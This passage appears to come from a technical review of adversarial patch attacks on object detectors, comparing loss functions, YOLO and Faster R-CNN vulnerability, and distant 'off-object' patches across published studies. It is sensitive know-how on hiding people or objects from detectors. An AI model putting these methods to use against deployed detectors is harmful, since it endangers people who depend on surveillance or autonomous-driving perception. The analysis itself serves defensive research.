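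In Faster R-CNN, unlike in YOLO, lowering a box's RPN score may not remove it, because the RPN passes on its highest-scoring proposals however low their scores are. If the RPN keeps 300 proposals and a patch lowers the score of every box on a person from 0.95 to 0.30, some of those boxes still reach the classifier when fewer than 300 other proposals score above 0.30. The patch therefore has to lower the boxes' rank, which the hinge at −1 does not measure.

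Even so, Wu and colleagues' loss uses only RPN scores for this type of detector, and their patches greatly reduced its accuracy. This is likely because both stages use the same feature map, so a patch that disturbs the features enough to lower objectness probably also makes the person harder to classify. A loss on the second stage acts directly on the final decision, but each iteration covers only the proposals that the RPN has passed on, and others may replace them as the patch changes.

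### Later comparisons

Many attacks adopted the maximum objectness loss after 2019. Among the attacks whose losses Cao and colleagues list, three later ones lower objectness alone, one lowers the class score alone and two lower the product of the two scores. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still trains on YOLOv2 with the maximum objectness loss, and the stated reason for using that detector is to allow comparison with earlier work. The loss is therefore popular partly out of habit, and its popularity does not mean that each new attack has confirmed the ranking.

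Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* because earlier attacks had disagreed about whether it was better to lower objectness or the product of objectness and the class score. They trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to recognise 21 kinds of snack or 10 kinds of fruit, then optimised patches to hide these items. Lowering the product was the most effective in all four combinations of detector and dataset, which reverses the top two places of the 2019 ranking. Of the two single scores, objectness worked well on YOLOv5 and the class score on Faster R-CNN. Na and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' designs. In YOLOv5, they argue, a strong objectness score can keep a box when only the class score falls, whereas Faster R-CNN's second stage examines the region again, so lowering objectness may not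 be enough.

The reversal may have a simple cause. Where Thys and colleagues used the score for "person", Na and colleagues use the highest score of any class, so that the object disappears under every name:

L_prod = max ( oᵢ · maxₖ cᵢ(k) )

where cᵢ(k) is the score of box i for class k. In the teddy-bear example, this loss falls only from 0.855 to 0.54, and the optimiser continues to push on the box. The change removes the main weakness of the product loss. The detectors and objects are different too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal is due to the new formula.

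The result for Faster R-CNN also depends on a narrow margin over random noise. On the snack images, a patch of random noise made 65.7% of the objects disappear. Patches trained with the product loss raised this to 73.7% when training started from plain grey and to 81.5% when it started from a random pattern. Changing the starting pattern therefore made a difference of about 8 points, as much as the weaker patch gained over noise. The gap was much wider on YOLOv5, where noise made 33.6% of the objects disappear and either trained patch made about 91% disappear.

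A smaller piece of evidence also suggests that class scores matter more for Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that removing the class loss from its attack raised the result on Faster R-CNN from 29.27 to 34.23, which appears to mean a weaker attack. The results on YOLOv5 and SSD, another one-stage detector, fell slightly. But that class loss steers the patch towards a chosen class, so the attack may relabel objects instead of hiding them.

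### YOLO versions without an objectness score

The 2019 ranking does not directly apply to YOLO versions without a separate objectness score. An attacker cannot compute L_obj, and L_prod becomes the same as L_cls because there is nothing to multiply the class score by. This leaves only L_cls, which ranked last on YOLOv2. L_cls works under better conditions in these versions because the class score is the whole confidence. Lowering a person score from 0.95 to 0.3 is enough to take that "person" box below a threshold of 0.4.

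Relabelling is still a risk, but a smaller one, where the class scores are independent, as they are in YOLOv8 and later versions. The "person" score can fall to 0.3 while "teddy bear" stays at 0.02. If "teddy bear" does rise to 0.6, the detector still keeps the box, with a score of 0.6. The attacker must still choose between lowering the person score alone and lowering the highest score of any class. Lowering the highest score works like lowering objectness, and it also tends to waste training on other objects, such as a nearby bus.

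*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes an attack on YOLOv10 that lowers the highest raw class score instead of objectness. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs. One is trained to give a single box per object, so the detector doesn't need NMS. The other gives several boxes per object and is normally switched off after training. The attack lowers the scores in both. Its patterns are made of cells coloured from fixed camouflage palettes, and the optimiser moves only the points that define the cells.

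AP was between 0.39 and 0.42 when these patterns were pasted into the boxes of people in COCO photographs, compared with 0.45 for unoptimised cells of the same colours. On computer-generated people whose clothes the pattern covered completely, AP fell from between 0.59 and 0.70 to between 0.26 and 0.29. A loss based on class scores can therefore substantially lower the AP of a detector that has no objectness score. The larger drop in the second test is probably due more to how much of the person the pattern covered than to the loss, although the images and the length of training also differed. Neither test compared this loss with another.

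Yan and colleagues compare attacks on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, including the 2019 method. On INRIA, the 2019 method reduced mAP to 16.24% on YOLOv8 and 15.78% on YOLOv9, T-SEA reduced it to 12.35% and 11.89%, and their own method reduced it to 7.42% and 6.95%. They do not explain what replaced objectness in the 2019 attack on these two detectors, and the methods differ in more than the loss. The 2019 method and T-SEA both lower objectness in their original form, but their results are about 4 points apart, so the remaining 5 points between T-SEA and Yan and colleagues' method could also come from something other than the loss.

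## One-stage and two-stage detectors compared under the same attack

According to *DPAttack*, two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, and several other experiments seem to support this. A fair comparison needs an equally good attack on each design, but the losses that work on YOLO have no exact counterpart in Faster R-CNN. A detector may therefore score well under attack only because the patch is weak.

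### What a second stage changes

In YOLO, a low objectness score is enough to remove a box, but in Faster R-CNN it only lowers the box's rank among the proposals. A proposal with an objectness score of 0.2 can still reach the second stage, where the classifier can give it a person score of 0.95. The standard design reports that person score without multiplying it by the objectness score.

The region proposal network (RPN) drops the person only if enough other proposals outrank the person's. To cause this, an attack can lower the person's score or raise the scores of other regions. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018) uses one loss term to lower the scores of correct boxes and another to raise those of background regions. Liu and colleagues designed DPatch to be the only region the RPN identifies as an object. If the classifier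 then labels the promoted regions as background, the detector reports neither them nor the person.

Faster R-CNN's second stage also adjusts each box again. If an attack shifts a box until it covers only half of a person, YOLO outputs the box in that position, while Faster R-CNN can still move it back, provided the features under it look like part of a person.

Two-stage detectors are vulnerable because a patch can corrupt the feature map that both stages share. The map comes from the backbone, the convolutional layers that turn pixels into features, and one-stage detectors have a backbone too. The first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), is also a one-pass detector itself, with "object" and "background" as its only classes. Li and colleagues therefore treat the RPN and a complete one-stage detector as the same kind of module, and they attacked five two-stage and eight one-stage detectors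 with one method. They point out that once the RPN fails, the classifier has no correct proposals to work on. Having only two classes also makes the attacker's task easier, since a box that stops being an "object" can only become "background", whereas a YOLO box may be relabelled as another class, such as "teddy bear".

A two-stage detector could be harder or easier to fool than a one-stage detector, because its second stage may still detect a person despite the patch but also gives the attacker another place to make the detector miss them.

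### Region pooling and thin patterns

*DPAttack* argues more specifically from the size of the feature maps, which it gives as 4 times smaller than the image along each side in Faster R-CNN and 32 times smaller in YOLOv4. It infers that each feature in Faster R-CNN has a smaller receptive field, so a local pattern affects fewer features. Region pooling then collects all the features inside a proposal, and because they contribute equally to the classification, the undisturbed ones dilute the pattern's effect.

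The inference about receptive fields is doubtful. Ten stacked 3 × 3 convolutions without downsampling produce a map as large as the image, yet each feature in it depends on a 21 × 21 pixel area. The factor of 4 isn't general either, since it is roughly 16 in the original Faster R-CNN.

The point about pooling is more plausible. If pooling divides a proposal into 7 × 7 cells and a patch disturbs 10 of them, 39 remain intact. But the layers after pooling usually give each cell its own weights, so a patch on the torso may disturb the cells that matter most.

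*DPAttack* tested its attack on photographs from a contest that allowed changes to at most 2% of the pixels. The attack had access to the detector's weights and computed a separate pattern of thin lines for each image. An attack counted as a success only if the detector no longer drew any of the boxes it had drawn on the clean image.

A grid of two horizontal and two vertical lines on each object hid every object in 100% of images on YOLOv4 and 61.5% on Faster R-CNN. With a single line in each direction, the rates were 75% and 15.3%. Requiring every object to be hidden makes success harder against a detector that draws many boxes. An attack that hides each object with a probability of 95% succeeds on about 86% of images with three objects but only 60% of images with ten. The same grid altered more pixels on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv4, which suggests that Faster R-CNN drew more or larger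 boxes. The share of boxes that survived is a better measure, and with the two-by-two grid it was 15.38% for Faster R-CNN and zero for YOLOv4. All these results may come from only 52 of the contest set's 1,000 images, because the success rates for single shapes are all multiples of 1/52 to within a tenth of a percentage point.

*RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacked the same pair of detectors on the same contest images. The method repeatedly moves its changes to the most influential pixels and removes changes that have little effect. It also makes one altered version of each image to fool both detectors. Without a limit on the number of altered regions, it hid 99.9% of objects from YOLOv4 and 99.6% from Faster R-CNN while changing 0.42% of the pixels. On VOC 2007, another standard set of photographs, it hid every object from both detectors.

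The gap reappears when the attack is weaker. In a test on images of sheep, Huang and colleagues skipped the refinement and only altered pixels at the centre of each box. This removed 98.0% of the boxes on YOLOv4 but only 72.9% on Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN was therefore harder to defeat, but it did not withstand the refined attack. These digital patterns were made for one image at a time, with access to both detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how a single printed patch would perform when it has to work in every scene.

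### Four detectors and their own patches

Wu and colleagues made a comparison closer to that case. They trained one universal patch per detector, pasted it onto people in COCO photographs, and measured average precision (AP) for people. Their two-stage detectors, R50-C4 and R50-FPN, are versions of Faster R-CNN with the same 50-layer backbone design. R50-C4 proposes regions from features at one resolution, while R50-FPN uses a pyramid of features at several resolutions.

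| Detector | Design | AP, no patch | AP, grey patch | AP, patch trained on this detector | AP, patch trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | one-stage | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | one-stage | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| R50-C4 | two-stage | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| R50-FPN | two-stage | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 |

Each Faster R-CNN variant keeps a higher AP under its own patch than either YOLO does under its own. The gap remains after accounting for differences in clean AP. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, defines attack success as 1 minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean one. By that formula, the detectors' own patches achieve 83% on YOLOv2 and 78% on YOLOv3, but 69% on R50-C4 and 71% on R50-FPN.

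The grey patch lowers the scores of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 by about 16 points each and those of the two Faster R-CNN variants by 32 to 33 points. Replacing grey with the optimised pattern lowers the YOLO scores by a further 37 and 48 points, compared with 21 and 27 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN thus loses more than YOLO when part of a person is covered, but less from the pattern itself. This is hard to reconcile with the pooling argument, because if intact features could make up for disturbed ones, Faster R-CNN should also cope better with a plain grey rectangle.

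### A strong detector or a weak patch

The patch trained on YOLOv2 lowers the AP of both Faster R-CNN variants more than patches trained on those variants do. An attacker with a detector's weights should be able to do at least as well against it as someone who optimised against another model, so the optimisation against these two variants missed a better patch. The AP left after an attack is only an upper limit on the AP under the best possible patch, and for these two variants the limit in the fifth column is clearly too high.

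The loss is an obvious possible cause of the difference between the detectors. In 2019, Wu and colleagues trained on the "person" score for YOLO but only on RPN scores for Faster R-CNN, so the loss didn't include the second stage's decision. Na and colleagues found that class scores work better than objectness against Faster R-CNN, which suggests the same weakness. In 2022, Yu and colleagues still defined the attack on two-stage detectors by the RPN's output.

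But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because a loss on the RPN can also produce a fairly strong patch. The R50-FPN patch, trained with the same kind of loss, lowered R50-C4 to 20.9, compared with 24.5 for R50-C4's own patch and 21.1 for the YOLOv2 patch. It was also stronger than the R50-C4 patch on the other seven detectors that Wu and colleagues tested, so something else must have gone wrong in the training on R50-C4.

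Image size may have affected the results. When Wu and colleagues trained patches on Faster R-CNN, they resized images so that the shorter side had 250 pixels, but they used 800 pixels in the test. A person 100 pixels tall in training would therefore be 320 pixels tall in the test. They chose the smaller training size because it gave more effective patches, which suggests that optimising at the test size was difficult. For YOLO, they used 640 × 640 pixels in both training and testing.

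The results also vary between copies of the same design. Wu and colleagues retrained R50-FPN from scratch, and the copy had different weights but almost the same clean AP, 82.1. A patch trained on the copy lowered its AP to 18.8, compared with 23.5 for the original under its own patch. This difference of about 5 points is nearly as large as the gap between R50-FPN and YOLOv3 in the table. A patch trained jointly on the copy and YOLOv2 lowered the copy's AP to 16.8, a loss of 80%, which is slightly more than YOLOv3 lost under its own patch.

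In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Faster R-CNN kept more of its AP under the patches they made. But part of this advantage came from the patches, and a better-trained patch removed most of it on at least one copy of the detector.

### Comparisons from 2026

MohajerAnsari and colleagues found Faster R-CNN the easiest of three detectors to attack. Their black-box method, PatchBandit, makes a new patch for each image. It succeeded on 89.7% of images with Faster R-CNN, 77.5% with YOLOv5 and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector that is not a version of YOLO despite its name. The median patch covered 0.92% of the image on Faster R-CNN and 8.32% on the other two. The order stayed the same when every patch was fixed at 80 pixels on a side, with success rates of 66.2%, 48.2% and 36.0%, so patch size does not explain it.

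The definition of success might explain some of the difference between the detectors. In PatchBandit, an attack succeeds when the score of the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. This includes cases where the object keeps its box but gets a different label. In one example, a boat is labeled "cat" with a score of 0.92. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities for a box add up to 1, so that "cat" score would leave at most 0.08 for "boat", which is below the 0.10 limit. YOLOv5 scores each class independently, so the "boat" score could stay high. The rule may therefore make Faster R-CNN look easier to fool than a test that required the box to disappear would.

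Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a typical score drop of 0.075 on Faster R-CNN, which is impossible if nearly 90% of the attacks lowered the score by 0.25 or more. The median number of queries for the same setting is 177 in one table and 8 in another. Neither problem shows that the success rates are wrong, but both are reasons not to rely on small differences.

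Yan and colleagues' set-up is closer to Wu and colleagues', with one patch per detector for all images. They count each detector's output on clean images as 100% and report the mean average precision (mAP) that remains under attack. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, Faster R-CNN kept 28.40% under its own patch, and seven YOLO models kept between 0.89% and 18.87%. On COCO, Faster R-CNN kept 8.31%, YOLOv4 kept 11.25%, and the other YOLO models kept less than 4%. Yan and colleagues write that attacks generally worked better on INRIA, but all eight detectors kept less mAP on COCO. They also tested five earlier attacks on INRIA, and Faster R-CNN kept the most mAP under four of them.

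Yan and colleagues' cross-detector results bear on the suspicion about the RPN loss, but their table's header and the text conflict over which axis lists the attacked detectors. If the columns listed the detectors used for training, the YOLOv2 patch would reduce YOLOv4 to 0.08%, while YOLOv4's own patch would reduce it only to 18.87%. More plausibly, the columns list the attacked detectors, and YOLOv2 is easy to fool with any of the patches. On this reading, the patches trained on YOLO models left Faster R-CNN with 32% to 44% on INRIA and 14% to 24% on COCO. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself worked best against it on both datasets, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. Yan and colleagues' loss uses the confidence of "person" boxes, which only the second stage of Faster R-CNN can supply, so the result fits the idea that aiming a patch only at the RPN puts the attacker at a disadvantage.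 However, they did not report a grey control, so it isn't clear how much of each drop came from the patch covering part of the person.

The attacks in these comparisons differ in almost every respect:

| Comparison | Attacker's access | Patch | Measure | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | weights | one pattern for all images, on each person | AP for people | Faster R-CNN, under its own patches |
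| *DPAttack* | weights | thin lines, new for each image, under 2% of pixels | images with every box removed | Faster R-CNN |
| Huang and colleagues, no limit on regions | weights | selected pixels, new for each image, 0.42% of pixels | boxes removed | almost equal |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | scores only | one square, new for each image, median 0.92% to 8.32% of the image | top class suppressed | YOLOS, then YOLOv5 |
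| Yan and colleagues | weights | one pattern for all images, on each person | mAP relative to clean output | Faster R-CNN on INRIA, YOLOv4 on COCO |

PatchBandit's result shows that which design is more vulnerable can change with the attacker's access, the patch and the measure, but it does not refute Wu and colleagues' result. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) provides a baseline because it pasted patches onto COCO images without optimising them for object detection. Faster R-CNN lost 8.8% of its mAP, and YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 lost between 7.9% and 9.1%, so the two-stage design gave no advantage against these generic patches. The differences between designs seem to depend mostly on how well an attacker can optimise against each one.

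### Anchor-free and NMS-free heads

A detector's head is its last layers, which turn features into boxes and scores. Recent YOLO versions have changed the head in three ways that could matter to an attacker.

The first change removes the preset box shapes. In an anchor-free head, each position on the feature map predicts its distance to each of the object's four sides. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, YOLOv8 uses grids of 80, 40 and 20 cells on a side, which gives 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidate boxes. Three preset shapes per cell, as in YOLOv5, would give 25,200. A person still covers many positions, so the attacker has to suppress many boxes at once. Wu and colleagues tested their patches on FCOS, an anchor-free detector that they had not used in training, and its AP fell substantially in the digital test. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector they tested with printed posters, though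 it resisted their printed shirts quite well.

The second change, dropping the objectness score, appears to have made little difference to the strength of the attack. On INRIA, Yan and colleagues' patches left 6.19% mAP on YOLOv5, which has the score, and about 7% on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, which lack it.

The third change, introduced in YOLOv10, is a head that needs no non-maximum suppression (NMS). Training pushes this head to score one box on each person high and the others low, for example at 0.92, 0.10 and 0.05. An attacker might then have to suppress only the highest-scoring box, because the others are already below the threshold. But the boxes compete for the high score, so when the patch lowers the top score, another may rise. It is unclear from the structure alone which effect is stronger.

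Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, attacked detectors with all these kinds of head. They trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested every patch on every detector. The loss was the highest objectness score for YOLOv7 and the highest class score for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. For YOLOv10, they added the highest class score from the NMS-free outputs to the highest from the extra outputs that the detector uses only in training. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches trained on other families. The NMS-free head was therefore not an obvious weakness, although these models differ from older ones in much more than the head.

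The same experiment is further evidence, after R50-C4, that a detector can be vulnerable even when patches trained on it work poorly. Patches trained on most other detector families worked better against YOLO-NAS, a YOLO variant, than patches trained on YOLO-NAS itself. The same was largely true of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Bayer and colleagues also found that all the detectors were sensitive to plain patches of medium grey, possibly because training pipelines fill empty parts of images with that shade. A grey control may therefore do more than cover the object. The study included no Faster R-CNN model, so it doesn't show how the new heads compare with a two-stage detector.

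In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv10. AP for people on COCO was 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with grey ones. In their simplest experiment, which retrained the detector and the patch in turn, the strongest combination lowered AP by a further 0.16, to about 0.36. This is higher than the 10.7 (0.107 on this scale) that Wu and colleagues recorded for YOLOv2, but it doesn't show that YOLOv10 is harder to fool, because the tests differed. In the 2026 test each person had only a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so even if the detector had missed every patched person, it could still have found the other half, for an AP of very roughly 0.3. The 2026 test also averaged AP over stricter overlap limits, which lowers all its figures.

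## Digital experiments with patches placed away from the object

In most of the experiments so far, the patch covered part of the object. If the patch can work from outside the object, a single poster could in principle hide everyone who walks past it. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a paper on defences, distinguishes "over-patch", "close-patch" and "far-patch" attacks because they suit different attackers. For example, someone who can put up a sign beside a road may be unable to stick anything on a pedestrian.

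### Two ways to act from a distance

A distant patch can lower the scores of the boxes on the object because the receptive field of each score often extends well beyond the object. A wide receptive field normally helps the detector, since an object's surroundings are a clue to what it is.

Not all pixels in the receptive field have the same influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much an output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. A pixel at the centre of the receptive field affects the output through many chains of connections, while a pixel at the edge has very few, so the influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. For n layers of k × k filters with equal weights, the receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the curve is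 only

√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the influence of its pixels falls off from the centre with a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. A pixel 10 pixels from the centre has about 2% of the central pixel's influence. Using four times as many layers makes the receptive field four times as wide but only doubles the standard deviation. Downsampling widens the curve, and training can too, but a patch should still have less effect at greater distances. The formula describes small changes, whereas a patch replaces pixels completely, so its effect may extend further than the curve suggests.

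The patch can also attract boxes to itself. Suppose the region proposal network (RPN) of Faster R-CNN keeps 300 proposals and the best one on a person ranks 20th. If a patch adds 290 proposals with higher scores, the person's proposal drops to 310th and never reaches the classifier, even though its score has not changed. This effect, called proposal capture, can't hide a distant person from YOLO in the same way, because YOLO has no such limit on the number of boxes and boxes on the patch do not overlap the person. Boxes on the patch can still lower YOLO's average precision (AP).

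The raw scores on the object, before ranking and non-maximum suppression (NMS), would distinguish the two mechanisms. They fall if the patch acts through the receptive field, but they can stay the same if the patch captures the proposals. Indirect tests are also possible, and most of the published evidence is indirect. Letting more proposals through should restore detection of an object lost to capture, while moving the patch further away or shrinking the detector's receptive field should restore detection of an object lost through the receptive field.

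### DPatch and its impossible pixels

Liu and colleagues trained DPatch to capture the proposals by replacing the annotations of each training image with a single box around the patch and adjusting the patch to make the detector's output match. The standard patch measured 40 × 40 pixels and sat in the top left corner. On VOC 2007, it lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%. YOLO's mAP reportedly fell from 65.7% to 0.00%, but the results for the dataset's 20 classes average 3.4%, so the zero is probably a misprint.

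False boxes on the patch can't explain all of this. For seven classes, YOLO's AP under attack was 9.1%, or one eleventh. The standard AP for VOC 2007 averages precision at eleven levels of recall, starting at zero, so one eleventh suggests that the most confident box was correct but that YOLO correctly detected fewer than a tenth of the objects. Some of the other objects may still have had a box, but with the wrong label or position. In one example, YOLO reported a bicycle as a sofa and a person.

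Liu and colleagues support the capture explanation with maps of the regions that the detectors proposed. The regions were spread over the image without the patch but concentrated in the corner with it. However, the maps would look the same if the patch had lowered the scores on all the objects, leaving only the boxes in the corner. Liu and colleagues also found that the patch's position made little difference, as a 20-pixel patch left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 25.14% in a fixed corner and 25.51% at random positions. If the patch acted through the receptive field, its effect should depend on its distance from the object, although averaging over many images could hide this.

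Patch size made little difference. Patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels, all trained to look like a cow to Faster R-CNN, left it with an mAP of 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%. The target class mattered much more, since a patch trained to look like a boat left it with 33.50%.

A patch of 20 × 20 pixels may be so effective because Liu and colleagues did not clip its values to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel with a value of 50 has fifty times the effect of full brightness on the first layer of the network. Lee and Kolter compared DPatch with their own patch on YOLOv3, with and without clipping, using photographs from COCO:

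| Patch | mAP at threshold 0.001 | mAP at threshold 0.1 | mAP at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The two tests differ in more than clipping. The unclipped patches measured 120 × 120 pixels and stayed in the top left corner. The clipped ones varied in size, angle and brightness and appeared anywhere in the image, which makes the attack harder. The table therefore shows that DPatch is weak under realistic conditions, but we can't tell from it how much of DPatch's strength came from pixel values outside the valid range.

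### Why DPatch fails to hide other objects

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's single annotation causes the problem. In training, YOLO assigns each annotated object to one grid cell, so when the patch is the only annotation, its cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low even if it still detects everything else in the picture. The loss may include a penalty for the objectness scores of the other objects, but not for their positions or classes. YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence and continued to detect the other objects, as one would expect from a detector with no limit on the number of boxes.

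Lee and Kolter keep the real annotations and maximise the detector's error on them. Every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses every object. This encourages the patch to act through the receptive field, but their evidence that it does so is limited. They plotted the box scores before NMS for a random image and concluded that the patch attracted most of the proposals, which sounds more like capture. Their mAP also includes any false boxes on the patch.

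Some of the drop in mAP may come from the patch covering objects. A patch 80 to 120 pixels on a side covers 4% to 8% of a 416-pixel square image, and sometimes lands on an object when placed at random. Lee and Kolter do not give the mAP for a plain patch, but they write that the clipped DPatch is only marginally better than a random image. If so, a random pattern would leave an mAP of roughly 40%, and up to 16 of the 42 points that YOLOv3 lost under their patch could be due to covering and clutter.

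Researchers still use both methods. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) attacks YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with DPatch and "Robust DPatch", the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's name for Lee and Kolter's method.

### Faint background patches on thirteen detectors

Li and colleagues tested separate losses for the two mechanisms on five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the losses use the outputs of the RPN. Their class loss applies to every box that lies on a real object and still has a reasonable score for it:

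L_class = − Σ log s(ĉ)

where s(ĉ) is the score of the strongest wrong class, which in the RPN is always "background". A shape loss pushes the same boxes away from their correct positions:

L_shape = exp( − Σ d² )

where d is the error in each of a box's four coordinates. Neither loss can fall unless a patch in the background affects boxes on an object, so both test the receptive field. The false-box loss instead applies to background boxes that overlap the patch:

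L_false = − Σ log s(c′)

where s(c′) is the score of the strongest object class. This is a loss for capture.

Li and colleagues made new patches for each image and placed them at some distance from the objects, where the gradient was strongest. The patches changed the background faintly instead of replacing it, typically by 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 for Faster R-CNN and 8 for the one-stage detectors. Unlike a printed poster, these patches are hard to see, and each fits only the photograph it was made for.

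These are the results for four of the detectors on 2,000 COCO images, given as mAP at an overlap limit of 0.5:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Class loss | Shape loss | False-box loss | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
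| YOLOv3 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The class loss lowered mAP on all thirteen detectors, which shows that patches can act through the receptive field. The class loss did at least as much damage as the false-box loss on all five versions of Faster R-CNN, but less on all eight one-stage detectors. Much of the damage to YOLO may therefore come from false boxes rather than missed objects. Both families lost about 42% of their mAP under the combined attack, but the changes used against the one-stage detectors were almost twice as strong, so the similar losses don't show that the families are equally vulnerable.

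Li and colleagues also used the false-box loss to create false "person" boxes in the one-stage detectors. If mAP gives each of the 80 COCO classes equal weight, reducing the AP for "person" to zero can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. But mAP fell by 1.9 to 7.9 points, so the patches must have affected other classes too, by creating other false boxes or by disturbing real detections. A loss designed for capture may therefore also act through the receptive field.

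### Distance, object size and transfer

Li and colleagues moved the patches away from the objects and measured the distance relative to each object's longest side. On all five versions of Faster R-CNN, the class and shape losses did less damage as the distance grew. In one example, a person who was missing from the output at a distance of 0.2 gradually reappeared as the distance rose to 0.6. This matches the decline that Luo and colleagues derived. MohajerAnsari and colleagues rely on the same tendency in their black-box search, which favours regions that contain objects because suppression is usually stronger there.

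Small objects suffered far more than large ones. The table gives mAP before and after the attack for the smallest and largest of four size groups:

| Faster R-CNN version | Smallest objects | Largest objects |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19.5 → 4.4 | 64.1 → 60.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 → 2.7 | 70.4 → 64.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.0 → 4.6 | 72.0 → 43.2 |

With ResNet-50, mAP fell by 87% for the smallest objects but only 9% for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that the receptive field around a small object contains more background, which gives the patch more influence. The detectors were also already much worse at finding small objects before the attack, so a smaller change in score was probably enough to make the detectors miss them. One patch can affect several objects if they are close together. Li and colleagues needed three patches per object when objects were widely spaced, but only 1.2 when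 they were closest.

The patches hardly transferred between the two families. Patches made on Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of the one-stage detectors by at most 2.1 points, and patches made on the one-stage detectors had similarly little effect on Faster R-CNN. Even within a family, the effect was usually small. Patches made on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 46.6% to 39.9%, while patches made on YOLOv2 itself lowered it to 22.3%.

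Liu and colleagues, in contrast, reported that DPatch transfers between detectors. A patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, and one trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02%. But DPatch is a strong, visible pattern trained on many images, with no limits on its pixel values. Li and colleagues' patches are faint and depend on the details of one image and one network, so their failure to transfer doesn't mean that a visible patch with valid colours would also fail.

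### Making YOLOv2 blind to one class

False boxes make the results above hard to interpret. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of earlier off-object attacks to these boxes. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) deals with the problem by ignoring false boxes that overlap the patch when calculating AP. It also tests only images in which the patch doesn't overlap any object of the target class, so its results can't be explained by the patch covering those objects either.

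Their patch measures 100 × 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the area of a 416 × 416 image, and sits in the top left corner. It lowers the score of one chosen class at the grid locations of the real objects but does not target objectness. One patch per class, trained on half of the selected VOC images and tested on the other half, reduced the mAP of YOLOv2 from 76.85% to 56.24%. Patches made for individual images had a similar effect, reducing it from 76.04% to 55.42%. White and random patches left it slightly above 76%.

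The effect varied greatly between classes. The AP fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes and from 75.41% to 65.2% for people, but hardly changed for dining tables. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a moving car, the AP fell from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians and from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars.

Saha and colleagues call this a "blindness attack", although YOLOv2 kept most of its AP. They used a confidence threshold of only 0.005, so even boxes with very low scores counted. More objects might disappear at a normal threshold. But the attack lowers only the class score, so an object may keep its box but get a different class label. To test this, they also made per-image patches that lower objectness. These reduced mAP to 58.49%, so a distant patch can also lower the detector's confidence that an object is present.

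Patch size made a large difference here, unlike with DPatch. When one patch was used for all images of a class, mAP was 76.47% with 50-pixel patches, almost the clean value, and 72.25% with 75-pixel patches. A patch covering 1.4% of the image had almost no effect when its pixel values were valid and false boxes on the patch were not counted.

### Training a detector to use less context

Saha and colleagues also shrank the receptive field by replacing the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot combine information from neighbouring positions. This detector's mAP was 59.55% on clean images and 59.57% under attack. This is the clearest evidence that their patch works through the receptive field, but it doesn't rule out capture in other attacks, since their measure ignores boxes on the patch. The change is also a poor defence, because it lowered mAP on clean images by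 about 17 points.

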